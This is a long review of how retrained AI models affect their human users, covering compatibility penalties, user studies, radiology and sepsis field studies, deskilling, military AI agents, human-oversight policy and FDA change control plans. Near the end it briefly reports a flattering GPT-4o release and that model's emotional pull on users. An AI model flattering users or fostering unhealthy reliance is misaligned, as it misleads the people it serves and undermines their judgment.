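- *L* is the ordinary loss, −log(*q*) for a correct answer with probability *q*. It takes no account of the old model.
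- *D*, which they call dissonance, equals *L* if the old model got the case right and 0 if it got it wrong.
- *λ* sets how much a new error matters compared with any other error.

If the new model gives the correct answer a probability of 40%, *L* is 0.92. With *λ* at 2, the total is 0.92 for a case the old model got wrong and 2.75 for one it got right. Each case the old model got right therefore has 1 + *λ* times the weight in training.

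This can change which candidate is chosen. Suppose a rival model is right on 86 of the 100 cases, but on 79 of the old 80. If each error counts as one unit of loss, the first model scores 12 + 8*λ* and the rival scores 14 + *λ*, so the rival has the lower loss once *λ* exceeds about 0.29. With unchanged habits, the team makes 93 correct decisions with the rival and 86 with the first model. After full relearning, it makes 95.8 with the rival and 96.4 with the first model. Choosing the rival therefore means 7 more correct decisions per 100 before habits change, but 0.6 fewer per 100 in the long run.

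Bansal and colleagues also tried training the new model to imitate the old one's probabilities, either on every case or only where the old model was right. Imitating it on every case also copies its mistakes. Penalizing only new errors worked best on all three of their data sets.

### Learning when to trust Marvin

To study how updates affect people, the researchers hired online workers to play a game. Players sorted box-like objects into defective and not defective with the help of an AI called Marvin. The game assigned the right answers at random, so players couldn't get better at sorting and could only learn when to trust Marvin. They either accepted its answer or pressed "compute", which always gave the right answer but earned nothing. An accepted answer earned 4 cents if it was right and cost 16 cents if it was wrong. Marvin started out 80% accurate, so accepting every answer earned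 nothing on average.

Marvin's errors followed a rule, such as failing on blue squares, that players could work out from their winnings. After 75 of the 150 rounds, its accuracy rose to 85%. For one group the rule stayed the same. For a second group it narrowed, for instance from blue squares to small blue squares, so the update was fully compatible. For the third group, the new rule covered some objects that Marvin had previously got right.

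The compatible update raised the team's score. The incompatible one lowered it below the score of teams whose Marvin had never changed, because players had to learn a new rule. Their scores dropped after the update and then leveled off again.

The payoffs help explain this. A player who knows the rule perfectly earns $3.20 per 100 objects before the update and $3.40 after learning the new rule. Accepting one new error costs the player 20 cents, made up of the 4 cents they would have earned and a 16-cent fine. A single unnoticed new error per 100 objects therefore cancels the benefit. Bansal and colleagues chose these payoffs to imitate high-stakes work, and an incompatible update would do less damage where errors have milder consequences.

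The game also made new errors unusually hard to spot, because nothing about an object revealed the right answer, whereas a radiologist can at least look at the scan. But players found out immediately whether they should have trusted Marvin, while the doctor in the readmission example may have to wait weeks.

### What compatibility costs on real data

The researchers then simulated updates on real records. They trained an old model on 200 examples and a new one on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs:

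| Prediction | Logistic regression, AUC | Compatibility | Neural network, AUC | Compatibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whether a convict will reoffend | 0.68 to 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.59 to 0.73 | 0.53 |
| Whether a borrower will fail to repay | 0.72 to 0.77 | 0.66 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 0.63 |
| Whether a patient will die in hospital | 0.68 to 0.77 | 0.40 | 0.71 to 0.84 | 0.76 |

Every new model ranked cases better than the old one, but it got wrong between 24% and 60% of the cases the old one had got right. These updates are extreme, because a model trained on 200 examples is right partly by luck, and few developers would increase their data 25-fold in one release.

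Raising *λ* showed that much of the loss was avoidable. At first, compatibility rose with little effect on the model's performance, but further increases in compatibility lowered performance noticeably more. A developer can plot this curve for a planned update and choose a point on it, and would need a good reason not to take at least the compatibility gains that barely affect performance.

The penalty might reduce accuracy even less if it covered only the cases that a given user sees. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (Martinez, Gal and colleagues, 2020) describes a doctor who mostly examines moles on faces. An update raises a program's overall accuracy from 70% to 90% but lowers its accuracy on faces to 60%. The paper's training loss can give extra weight to cases from one user's history and, separately, to cases the old model got right. The method tries several weightings for each user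 and keeps the one that does best on a held-out part of that user's history.

In tests on two data sets of students' answers to exercises, where the model predicted whether a student would answer correctly, personalizing the update improved the trade-off between accuracy and compatibility by about 20% on average. One student's trade-off improved by over 300%, but among the ten students listed for each data set, the median gain was about 10% in one set and 4% in the other, and the trade-off worsened for three of the ten in each.

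The method relies on users' future cases resembling their past ones. The researchers shuffled each user's history before splitting it, so the test could not show what happens when a user's work changes. Personal versions could also confuse a team, since two doctors on the same ward might get different answers about the same patient.

### Why retrained networks make new errors on old cases

Ordinary training minimizes the average loss, so a new error in one case can be offset by a new success in another. Many settings of a network's parameters give nearly the same average loss, and the random starting values and the order of the examples partly determine which one training reaches. Two networks trained on the same records will usually agree about clear cases and differ on some borderline ones, such as patients whose risk is close to the alarm's threshold.

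Retraining on new data can also change how a network handles cases that have little to do with those data, because it uses many of the same parameters for every case. After the hospital opens its cancer unit, the retrained model may give more weight to temperature, to catch infections, and less to breathing rate. It may then miss a blood clot in a patient whose only sign is fast breathing.

Even when training starts from the old network instead of from scratch, the update can lose some of what the old network learned. A network that trains on one task after another can lose its ability to do the earlier ones, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Averaging the outputs of several networks reduces new errors, because some of the chance differences between the networks cancel, but running several networks takes more memory.

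### Regressions between language-model versions

*MUSCLE* (Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues, 2024), a study done largely at Apple, looked for the same problem in language models. Developers often fit a general model to one task by training an adapter, a small set of added parameters. When a new version of the general model comes out, they have to retrain the adapter. The researchers did this for several pairs of small models from 2023 and counted negative flips, questions the old version got right and the new one got wrong.

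Their remedy, also called MUSCLE, trains the new adapter further. The adapter predicts a text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Where its prediction is right, it learns to imitate the ordinary new version, and where it is wrong, the old version. Dividing the flips by the old version's accuracy and subtracting the result from 1 gives the compatibility:

| Update and test | Accuracy, old to new | Compatibility | Accuracy with MUSCLE | Compatibility with MUSCLE |
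|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 to 2, choosing how a text continues | 72.7% to 72.9% | 0.86 | 79.5% | 0.92 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, same test | 69.8% to 78.0% | 0.96 | 77.9% | 0.95 |
| Llama 1 to 2, school mathematics | 24.5% to 33.1% | 0.65 | 36.7% | 0.69 |
| Phi 1.5 to 2, school mathematics | 30.0% to 48.2% | 0.80 | 50.7% | 0.86 |
| Phi 1 to 1.5, school mathematics | 3.4% to 30.0% | 0.41 | 27.0% | 0.42 |

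In the first row, accuracy barely changed, but about 10 answers in 100 went from right to wrong and about as many went from wrong to right. A developer who compared only the two averages would have missed these changes.

MUSCLE cut the flips in that row by 40%. It also raised accuracy by almost 7 points, possibly because the adapter combined what two models had learned. A more accurate model makes fewer errors of every kind, so some of the improvement in compatibility is just higher accuracy. MUSCLE did little for the last pair, where the old version had learned almost nothing worth preserving, and it lowered accuracy there.

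Echterhoff and colleagues also count cases where both versions are wrong in different ways, since a user may have found a workaround for the old mistake. None of this work measured how well people did with the updated models, and the models are far weaker than current ones, so the sizes of these effects may not carry over.

### When people lose the model they know

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default in ChatGPT and removed GPT-4o for most users. People protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days the company restored the old model as an option. Lai (2026), in *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, analyzed 1,482 posts from the first nine days. About 13% described dependence on GPT-4o for work, and 27% described an emotional attachment to it. Users wrote that they had learned the model's quirks and built prompts and working routines around them, the kind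 of knowledge that an incompatible update makes useless.

Posts that mentioned losing the choice of model were also more likely to contain demands for rights or a say in the decision (27.7%, compared with 14.9% of other posts). But the posts came from only 381 accounts, all of which had chosen to use the hashtag. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) collected similar requests for the earlier model in both Japanese and English.

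OpenAI finally retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, with about two weeks' notice. Wu (2026), in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, studied 61,846 posts from the eight months around these events and concluded that a newer version doesn't necessarily replace the old one for users.

Complaints like these are poor evidence of what has changed in a model, because users can correctly notice that it behaves differently but misidentify the difference. Many users called GPT-4o's successors cold, but *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several generations of GPT models, tested such claims and found that the models' empathy had not changed.

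### Helping people relearn

People may be slow to revise their view of a model. *The Belief Update Gate* (Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju, 2026) reanalyzed an experiment in which 240 people saw an AI's answers, found out after each one whether it was right, and then rated how likely the AI was to be right in future. In 67.3% of 7,200 trials, the rating didn't change. Some of those people may have changed their minds slightly and rounded the number, so the figure may understate how much they learned. Ratings were more likely to change when the outcome was further from what the person had expected.

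Even an ideal learner would be slow without being told about an update. The benchmark that Biswas and colleagues use gives the belief after *c* right answers and *f* wrong ones as

(*S* × *p* + *c*) / (*S* + *c* + *f*)

where *p* is the earlier belief and *S* is the number of cases that the earlier experience counts for. Take a user who is 99% sure of the model on certain cases, on the strength of 200 of them. An update lowers its accuracy there to 90%, and the user sees 72 right answers and 8 wrong ones. The belief falls only to 96.4%. If the user knows about the update and counts the old experience as just 20 cases, it falls to 91.8%.

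**Release notes** should therefore at least announce the change. A note that gives only the rise in accuracy from 80% to 88% could encourage the user in the 100-case example to trust the AI on the 8 cases it used to get right and now gets wrong. A note that lists which kinds of cases the AI now handles better or worse would be more useful. Bansal and colleagues doubt that developers can always provide such a list, because the changes may be too numerous or follow no pattern that people can understand.

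Examples of how an update behaves can help users where a description fails. In *Assessing Policy Updates* (Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat, 2025), participants corrected a program that collected colored balls on a grid while avoiding lava. After each of five rounds, the system proposed a new version. One group only received a notice of the update. The others saw the old and new versions play side by side and could accept or reject the change. The demonstration used the same board as before, a random board, or the board on which the two versions' scores differed most.

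The last kind was significantly better at helping people tell whether an update had helped, particularly when the update had made the program worse. People otherwise tended to assume that their feedback had improved the program, even though the researchers had told them it might not. The system needed a known scoring rule to pick that board, whereas a hospital would need cases with confirmed outcomes. The most dramatic difference also may not be typical.

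**Practice on changed cases** goes further, because the user has to decide before seeing the answer. In the 100-case example, the new model corrects 16 of the old model's errors and makes 8 new ones, so 24 cases change. Practicing on those would take about a quarter of the time needed for all 100. But the new model is wrong on a third of them, compared with 12% overall, so users who saw only those cases would learn to trust it too little. The practice set should also include some unchanged cases. Bansal and colleagues mention retraining users but didn't test it, and they point out that experts won't have time for it if updates are frequent.

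**A choice of version** lets people finish a project or move their prompts before they switch. It works best when people can tell which version suits their work better, and the grid experiment suggests that they often can't without a good comparison. The developer also has to keep the old model running and safe. On a hospital ward, where nurses hand over patients at every shift, using two versions at once could cause more errors than the update itself. A fixed changeover date with an overlap period for practice seems better there.

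**Fewer and larger updates** give users time to benefit from what they relearn. With the earlier figures, a team that needs 300 cases to relearn gains overall only if the next update is more than 1,300 cases away. Small updates can be especially hard to justify, since Echterhoff and colleagues found more negative flips when the new version was only slightly better than the old. But waiting also leaves known errors in place, so a dangerous fault should be fixed in a separate release. Frequent releases do less harm where users can check each output quickly. Cursor can update its code suggestions several times a day partly because programmers judge each suggestion by reading it and don't need to remember where the last version tended to fail.

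### When compatibility gets in the way

Compatibility can also protect things that ought to change. The penalty for new errors is meant to protect only right answers, but an answer counts as right if it matched the record. If a false alarm has come true, it therefore counts as right, and the penalty makes the next model more likely to repeat it. A new version that imitates the old model may also inherit its biases, a risk that Echterhoff and colleagues acknowledge but did not study.

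Correcting a model's reasons can run into the same difficulty. When the nurse tells the ward program to ignore heart rate in patients on beta blockers, some answers that were right by luck will become wrong. A strong compatibility penalty works against the correction for those patients. The score also counts all errors equally, although an update that adds 8 false alarms and catches 16 patients who would have been missed is probably a good one.

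Users' habits may be the problem. If a nurse accepts every low score without looking at the patient, and each update is compatible with that habit, the nurse never has to change it. Some users wanted to keep GPT-4o, but OpenAI regarded its emotional pull as a fault and listed less unhealthy emotional reliance among GPT-5's improvements. Making GPT-5 compatible with what those users liked could have preserved the fault.

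Developers can partly address this by deciding in advance which behavior they want to change and excluding those cases from the penalty. The penalty then discourages only accidental new errors, and developers can explain the short list of deliberate changes in the release notes so that users can practice them. This doesn't help with faults that nobody has noticed yet, so a high compatibility score suggests less disruption but doesn't show that the old behavior was worth keeping.

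## What must an organisation provide?

Retraining a model safely takes a lot of staff time. Nurses must review one another's corrections, experts must label cases without seeing the model's answers, and doctors must practice on the cases affected by an update. If a hospital buys the software without changing its staffing, very little of this work will get done.

Most of the evidence on what organisations must provide comes from field studies, in which researchers spend months or years watching people at one workplace. These studies are good at showing how a system fails in daily use, but they rarely measure results and can't isolate a cause the way an experiment can.

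### Experts and developers on the same project

*When the Machine Meets the Expert* (van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman, 2021) is a two-year study of the developers of a machine-learning system meant to help a large international organization choose job candidates. The original goal was to use data to get the experts "out the loop", but the developers alternated between excluding the experts' knowledge and including it. They ended up with a way of hiring that relied on both machine learning and the experts' knowledge.

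The researchers explain this as mutual learning, in which working closely with the technology made people reflect on how they knew what they claimed to know. Suppose a model learns from past employees' ratings that people from small firms do badly. A recruiter may know that most of them joined one department, under a manager who rated everyone low. The developers couldn't have learned this from the ratings. She may also find out from the data that a question she has asked for years predicts nothing, which she probably wouldn't have discovered alone.

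Experts also have their own interests. *Hiring algorithms*, a later chapter by van den Broek, Sergeeva and Huysman (2024), reports that human-resources staff welcomed an AI hiring tool as a chance to raise their standing. Their enthusiasm is therefore weak evidence that such a tool picks better candidates.

Ferries show what can happen when designers and users know little about each other's work. *Collaborative Work with Highly Automated Marine Navigation Systems* reports interviews with nine designers of navigation technology and five navigators on two partly automated ferries. The navigators described themselves as a backup for the automation, taking over when necessary. The designers saw them as part of a larger control system but gave little weight to the skills and rules of thumb they use on the spot. A designer with that view has little reason to let navigators correct the system or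 to record why they took over.

### Someone whose job is to check

Experts who help build a system usually return to other work once the system is finished, but it still needs checking. In *Augmenting the algorithm*, Grønsund and Aanestad (2020) followed an organization in international maritime trade for two years as it introduced an algorithm for analysis and prediction. The organization had to create new roles and redistribute its experts' work rather than simply replace them with the algorithm.

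Grønsund and Aanestad divide the new work into auditing and altering. Auditors work out the right answers themselves and compare the algorithm's output with them. Altering means changing the algorithm or the way the organization collects its data. Auditing is of little use if nobody can act on the errors it finds, and developers who aren't told about those errors have to guess what to change.

An organisation has to make auditing a regular duty because one small sample can't reliably show whether a model's error rate has changed. Suppose an auditor checks 100 outputs a week and the model is normally wrong on 5% of them. Ten or more errors will occur by chance in about one week in 35, so one such week doesn't show that anything has changed. Four such weeks in a row almost certainly do. An organisation that audits only after complaints has no normal error rate to compare its results with.

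### Labels that match how experts work

An audit can be no more reliable than the answers it treats as correct. For *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (2021), Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf spent 11 months in the radiology department of a large American hospital they call Urbanside. They observed 31 meetings in which managers, most of them practising radiologists, evaluated AI tools. Five tools had looked excellent on paper, but none met expectations when the hospital tried them.

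| Tool | Accuracy its developers reported | What counted as right in the hospital's pilot | What the managers decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outlines brain tumors | 0.79 to 0.91 | One senior radiologist's outlines | Explore further |
| Estimates a child's bone age | 0.99 | The average of two radiologists' estimates | Explore further |
| Moves urgent chest X-rays up the queue | 0.85 to 0.97 | The consensus of two radiologists | Explore further |
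| Finds cancer on mammograms | 0.93 | Mostly one radiologist's judgment | Unclear |
| Classifies breast lesions on ultrasound | 0.88 | Mostly one radiologist's judgment | Unclear |

The accuracy figures are AUC values, except for the tumor tool, which has a similar score for how well two outlines match.

To find an explanation, the managers examined how people had produced the labels. For the mammogram tool, the experts had read each image without the patient's earlier ones, so that people and machine would work from the same information. People in the field regard doing that with a real patient as malpractice. The tool had outscored radiologists by 0.11 in the evaluation, but those radiologists lacked one of their most important sources of evidence, so the result is weak evidence of how the tool would compare with them in normal practice.

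The researchers describe this as a gap between "know-what" and "know-how". A label records an expert's conclusion but leaves out the comparing, measuring and consulting that made the expert willing to act on it. Developers can close part of the gap by giving labelers the full patient file or by waiting for the biopsy. Waiting takes time and money, and some questions never get a definitive answer. For example, radiologists have several standards for drawing the edge of a brain tumor, these give different results, and further tests do little to show which is right.

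The hospital's own pilots had the same weakness as the developers' tests, because they also relied on one radiologist's opinion as the standard, so some of the tools may have been better than they looked. In *The Illusion of Human AI Parity Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) criticise benchmarks for typically ignoring uncertainty in experts' answers. The effect can be large. If 10% of the labels on a yes-or-no question are wrong, a perfect model would score 90%, while a model that had learned all the labelers' mistakes would score 100% despite being right only 90% of the time.

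Asking more experts helps if their mistakes are unrelated. Three experts who are each right 85% of the time would then produce a correct majority about 94% of the time. But if all three lack the earlier images, they will tend to misjudge the same patients, and the majority won't be much more accurate than any one of them. Keeping the individual votes is also useful, because when experts split two to one, a model's answer that matches the minority's shouldn't count as a plain error.

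The managers couldn't establish how accurate the tools were, so they weighed the consequences of an error against what they might gain, which seems sensible. A chest X-ray tool that wrongly marks a scan as urgent changes only the order in which radiologists read the scans. The existing way of measuring brain tumors was so poor that, in one manager's words, "almost anything would be an improvement". Neither argument applied to the breast tools, and the ultrasound tool also took extra time because the radiologist had to draw boxes around each lesion.

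### Time and means to question an output

Once a tool is in use, its value depends on what people do when its answer differs from theirs. In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) studied 40 radiologists at the same hospital and documented over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools in much the same way. Radiologists formed their own opinion, then looked at the tool's result, which came without an explanation. In each department, the result differed from the radiologist's opinion in most of the cases the researchers saw.

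| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertainty before seeing the AI result | High | High | Lower |
| Evidence available | CT scans in thin slices, with many settings and views | Mammograms, sometimes ultrasound | One X-ray of a hand and a book of standard images |
| Usual response to a different result | Examine the marked spot closely | Dismiss it after a quick look | Look at the same images again |
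| Effect on the final diagnosis | Regularly changed it | Rarely changed it | Rarely changed it |

The lung radiologists zoomed in on the place the tool had marked, scrolled through the tissue around it, changed the contrast and opened older scans. These habits, which the researchers call interrogation practices, let a radiologist check a result without knowing how the tool had produced it. One doctor who faced three unexpected marks accepted two and overruled the third.

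The breast radiologists had less opportunity to question the tool's results. Each read more than 100 patients' images on a typical day, spending under three minutes on each patient. If the tool's result differs from the radiologist's for 70 of 100 patients, and questioning it properly takes two minutes, the radiologist needs another two hours and 20 minutes. After years of seeing marks that seemed useless, the radiologists had also learned not to bother, and one called the tool "just another step for me to do".

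The radiologists assessing bone age mainly lacked the means to question the tool. It gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, whereas they worked in whole years and had only one image to go back to. The hospital hadn't installed an existing method for highlighting the parts of the X-ray that had influenced the result. The differences between the tool's answers and the radiologists' may have mattered less than they seemed to, because published tests had found that the tool matched radiologists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95% of cases, and a difference of several months often leaves that answer unchanged.

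Lebovitz and colleagues suggest that people question a machine when it can reduce their uncertainty, when they have time, and when they have rich evidence to compare it with. The study covered three departments, which is too few to tell which condition matters most. The researchers had no long-term outcomes, so they can't show that the lung patients did better. A radiologist who often changes her mind after seeing the tool's result may be taking on its errors.

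Even so, the study points to some practical changes. Radiologists ask a colleague only when they are in doubt, but these tools produced a result for every case. Showing fewer results would leave more time to consider each one. A hospital could also work out how long it takes to question a result and shorten the daily list of cases to match, though this would give up some of the efficiency that vendors promise.

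A warning is easier to overrule when the user knows why the program gave it. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz says in Knowable Magazine that physicians override the warnings of rule-based programs about half the time. They can compare the rule behind a warning with what they know about the patient, whereas a neural network usually gives them no rule to compare.

### Somebody to act on the alert

A radiologist sees an AI tool's result because it appears during her work, but an alarm about a patient on another floor may not reach anyone in particular. Duke University Hospital dealt with this problem when it introduced Sepsis Watch, a program that estimates which emergency patients are developing sepsis. *Repairing Innovation* (Elish and Watkins, 2020) is a study of that project.

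The hospital assigned nurses on its rapid response team to monitor the program. When the program rated a patient as high risk, a nurse looked at the patient's record and called the emergency doctor, who decided on treatment.

This led to some awkward conversations, because a nurse who was not at the bedside had to interrupt a busy doctor with a score she couldn't fully explain. The nurses learned when to call and how to phrase it, and they used the patient's record to back up the score. Elish and Watkins call this repair work because the nurses mended the usual ways of working that the program had disrupted. Their study explains how the alerts came to affect care, but it didn't measure whether more patients survived.

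Hospitals can estimate in advance how much staff time alerts will take. If a program flags 18% of patients, as in the ward example, a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year will get about 20 alerts a day. At 15 minutes each, these take five hours of nursing time a day. A retrained model with a lower threshold could suddenly double that, so whoever approves a new version needs to know how many alerts the nurses can handle.

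The nurses are also well placed to improve the model because they hear immediately when a doctor disagrees and why, which is far more informative than a dismissed alarm. The hospital has to give them somewhere to record these disagreements and the reasons for them.

### When people lose the skill

All of these arrangements assume that people can still do the work well enough to notice an error. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*. Four Polish centers had introduced a program that points out possible growths. They compared colonoscopies that doctors did without the program in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

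| | Patients | Share in whom doctors found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived, without AI | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterward, without AI | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterward, with AI | 734 | 25.3% |

Detection without AI fell by 6.0 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.6 to 10.5.

The study was observational, so something else may have changed at the same time. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London replied that the number of colonoscopies had risen from 795 to 1,382, and that busier or more tired doctors might find fewer adenomas. The last row of the table is also a reason for caution, because doctors found fewer adenomas with the program than without it a few months earlier, although such programs have raised detection in trials. The later patients may simply have had fewer adenomas, or the doctors may have become less attentive in both kinds of examination.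 Three months also seems a short time to lose a skill built over 2,000 procedures. If the program did cause the fall, a change in attention, such as waiting for the program to point out adenomas, is a more likely explanation than lost ability.

In *From captain to button-presser*, operators of highly automated ferries report that their work shrank to starting the automation and stepping in when something went wrong. The researchers observed boredom, deskilling and stretched resources, and conclude that these effects worked against the better performance and safety that the automation was meant to bring.

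When users of a retrainable system lose skill, their decisions get worse and so do later versions of the model. Suppose the ward program gives 100 falsely low scores a year, and nurses catch 40 of them by looking at the patient. If they catch only 30 after two years of relying on the program, ten more patients miss early treatment and the developers receive ten fewer corrections. The drop in overrides can look like an improvement in the model. If developers treat accepted scores as correct, the missed errors also enter the next training set as correct answers.

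Regular work without the machine can keep staff in practice, but their results may be worse. In the colonoscopy trial that Sánchez describes, a program raised adenoma detection by about 14 percentage points. If a clinic did 100 of its 1,000 colonoscopies without the program, its doctors would miss adenomas in about 14 more patients than if they had used it. Practising on recorded examinations avoids this, but doesn't train doctors to handle the instrument. Either way, the clinic should measure its doctors' unaided detection rate before introducing the program, so that it can later tell whether the rate has fallen.

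### Current practice in defence

Armed forces face the same problems with less chance to learn from real use. RAND's *One Team, One Fight* (2025), a study for US Army Futures Command, examines the difficulties the Army might meet in pairing soldiers with AI for specific tasks. It compares this pairing to building a small unit, where soldiers learn to recognize one another's outline and walk in the dark, and to the way the best staffs gradually learn what their commander wants. RAND expects the Army to borrow from civilian examples but to have to adapt them substantially. The comparison with a small unit suggests that an incompatible update would be especially disruptive just before a deployment.

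In its 2025 DASH experiments, the US Air Force put software teams and military operators in the same room to work on tools for planning battles. In the third experiment, seven teams worked with American, Canadian and British operators, according to an official account on DVIDS, the US military's media service. The tools proposed courses of action, such as a route for a bomber with the refueling and air-defense support it would need.

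According to the Air Force, people took about 19 minutes to produce courses of action, and 48% were viable. The tools took under a minute, and the best ones reached 97%. The account includes no figures for operators using the tools, so it doesn't show augmentation or synergy. It also compares the best tools with people in general. If an operator needs ten minutes to check a tool's plan, the time saved falls from about 18 minutes to 8. One participant said some outputs were "about 80% solutions", which suggests people still had a good deal to do.

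The Air Force is reporting on its own program, and the test was easier than combat. Organizers added the effects of weather by hand because the simulation couldn't fully include them. The Air Force also reports that the team observed no hallucinations, or invented outputs, but doesn't say how hard anyone tried to provoke them. Still, the experiments were organized the way the hiring study recommends.

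Army Cyber Command has gone further in assigning authority. Its governance board decides whether an AI agent may do a task unsupervised, Riley Ceder of Military Times reported in October 2026. Each agent has the same work role as a human staff member, and the machine teams check in with the human team every day. The commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said a human was still in the loop for all the work at that point.

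Deciding an agent's permissions task by task seems right, because an agent may be reliable at sorting reports and poor at changing a firewall. The volume of work will make this difficult. Eubank said that an agent could finish in two days what had taken a support officer six months, or roughly 125 working days. If checking the work takes a twentieth as long as a person would take to do it, reviewing two days of output takes about six days. Reviewers will be under pressure to check less, and the board will need to know how often the checks still catch something. The agent's permissions should also lapse when a new model replaces the old one, since the evidence for them concerns the old version.

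### Can people oversee a machine at all?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Ben Green (2022) examines 41 policies from around the world and argues that policymakers expect too much of human overseers. Some of the policies restrict decisions that an algorithm makes alone, some require that officials be able to overrule it, and some require "meaningful" human involvement. All of them depend on people being able to recognize when the algorithm is wrong. Green argues from experiments and field evidence that people mostly can't, since they accept bad advice and override good advice.

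Green believes that policies requiring officials to review an algorithm's output can do harm. A government agency can defend a poor algorithm by pointing to the official who reviews it, and can blame that official when something goes wrong. Before an agency adopts an algorithm, Green would require it to justify using one at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works. The public could then review the plan.

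Other researchers accept much of the evidence but draw different conclusions. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, point out that besides correcting errors, people can take responsibility, treat the person affected with dignity, or slow a process down. An official who catches few errors may still be worth having for those reasons, as long as nobody claims that she makes the algorithm safe. Sterz and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, think that for oversight to work, the overseer needs the power to change the outcome, access to the relevant knowledge, control over her own actions, and suitable intentions.

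The clinical experiments mostly support Green's doubts. Physicians who used CORA corrected only 34% of its errors, even though it showed them its sources. At Urbanside, the breast radiologists would have fully complied with a rule requiring a doctor to review every result, yet they dismissed most of their tool's marks at a glance. The lung radiologists had the same kind of tool but questioned it regularly. This fits the view that oversight depends on conditions an organisation can provide, although nobody measured how many errors the radiologists caught.

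An organisation can measure how well its staff catch errors by planting known errors among practice cases and counting how many they catch. If they catch 20 of 50, the rate is 40%, with a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Repeating the test each year would also reveal a loss of skill. Staff may be more careful when they know they are being tested, so the result is probably an upper limit.

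### Who decides what

*Co-Explainers* (Herrera, García and colleagues, 2026) proposes that systems should explain an output, take feedback, update and then pass the matter on to whoever governs their use. It is a position paper without an experiment, but it makes the useful point that a doctor, an auditor and a regulator need different explanations because their tasks differ. People with different tasks also need different kinds of authority. When OpenAI was preparing the flattering version of GPT-4o, some testers felt that something was off, but OpenAI released it anyway.

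On the hospital ward, anyone who works with the program should be able to propose a correction, but a small group should approve it before it affects other people's patients. Rolling back needs fewer people, because a mistaken rollback usually does less harm than leaving a dangerous version running overnight. A rollback is still an update, so staff who have learned the new version need to hear about it. Whoever measures the team's performance should be independent of the group that approves changes, because that group has an interest in finding that its decisions worked.

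| Decision | Who could make it on the ward | What they need |
|---|---|---|
| Who may correct the model? | Any nurse or doctor who uses it | A quick way to mark a wrong output or reason, and a reply about what came of it |
| Who approves a change? | A senior nurse, a doctor and a developer together | Results on new patients, a list of new errors, and the expected number of alerts |
| Who can roll back? | The senior clinician on duty, without asking permission | The old version ready to run, and a way to tell all staff at once |
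| Who measures the team? | Someone who doesn't approve changes | Staff's unaided results, tests with planted errors, and patients' outcomes |

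## How may a system change after it has been approved?

If a hospital's program is a medical device, the staff and developers who agree on a retrained version may also need a regulator's permission to use it. A regulator approves a device because one version did well in tests, and retraining produces a version that hasn't been through them. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the US regulator, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), evaluates a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely unchanged, but AI devices are expected to change.

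A system's approval test results can stop being accurate even if nobody changes the system. Suppose a program detects pneumonia on chest X-rays in 90% of younger patients who have it and 70% of older ones. In the approval test, 80% of the patients with pneumonia were younger, so the program found 86% of cases. At a hospital where only 40% of patients with pneumonia are younger, the same program finds 78%.

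### Freeze, ask again or plan ahead

A regulator can allow only the version it has tested. Every hospital then uses the same program, staff don't have to relearn it, and when one hospital finds a fault, the others can check for it. But the hospital with older patients stays at 78%. According to Healthcare Dive, AI devices on the American market in December 2024 were "locked", meaning the algorithm could not change.

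A regulator can require a new application for every significant change. Each version then gets an independent review, but improvements reach patients later. If an application takes six months to prepare and review and the developers retrain the model every year, patients spend half of each year with a version that the developers have already improved.

The remaining choice is for the regulator to approve a range of changes in advance, together with the method for testing them. The manufacturer can then release any version that stays within the range and passes the tests. Since the regulator doesn't review the new version before release, patients' safety depends heavily on how good the agreed tests are.

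### Change control plans in the United States

Congress added this last option to US device law in December 2022 as a "predetermined change control plan". The current guidance is FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), which has the same three parts as FDA's December 2024 text. A manufacturer submits the plan with its application for the device, and FDA reviews them together.

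1. The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. FDA recommends a limited number of specific changes. The manufacturer also states how often it will make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether all customers will get the same version.
2. The modification protocol sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. It includes the criteria that a new version has to meet.
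3. The impact assessment covers the benefits and risks of the changes and how the manufacturer will reduce the risks.

For the pneumonia program, the description might be "retrain on X-rays from older patients to detect more of their pneumonia cases". The protocol would specify which hospitals supply the X-rays, who labels them, and how much sensitivity must rise. The impact assessment would cover the risk that the program gets worse for younger patients.

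The 2024 text has several hypothetical examples of what a plan covers:

| Device and planned change | Covered by the plan | Needs a new application |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive-care monitor, retrained to give fewer false alarms | False alarms fall and sensitivity stays within the agreed margin | The new model can also predict instability before it begins, and the manufacturer wants to claim this |
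| Skin-lesion program for primary care, extended to more phones and tablets | Two new phones have cameras that meet the stated minimum | The manufacturer wants to use a heat-sensing camera, or to offer a version to patients |
| Program that recommends ventilator settings, retrained for patients with one condition at particular sites | The new version passes the agreed tests, and only those sites get it | The manufacturer tested the new version against a different reference standard from the one in the protocol |

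A manufacturer that could choose a new standard after seeing the results could pick one that favored its new model. This risk explains the last example, which may seem strict because the change itself was in the plan.

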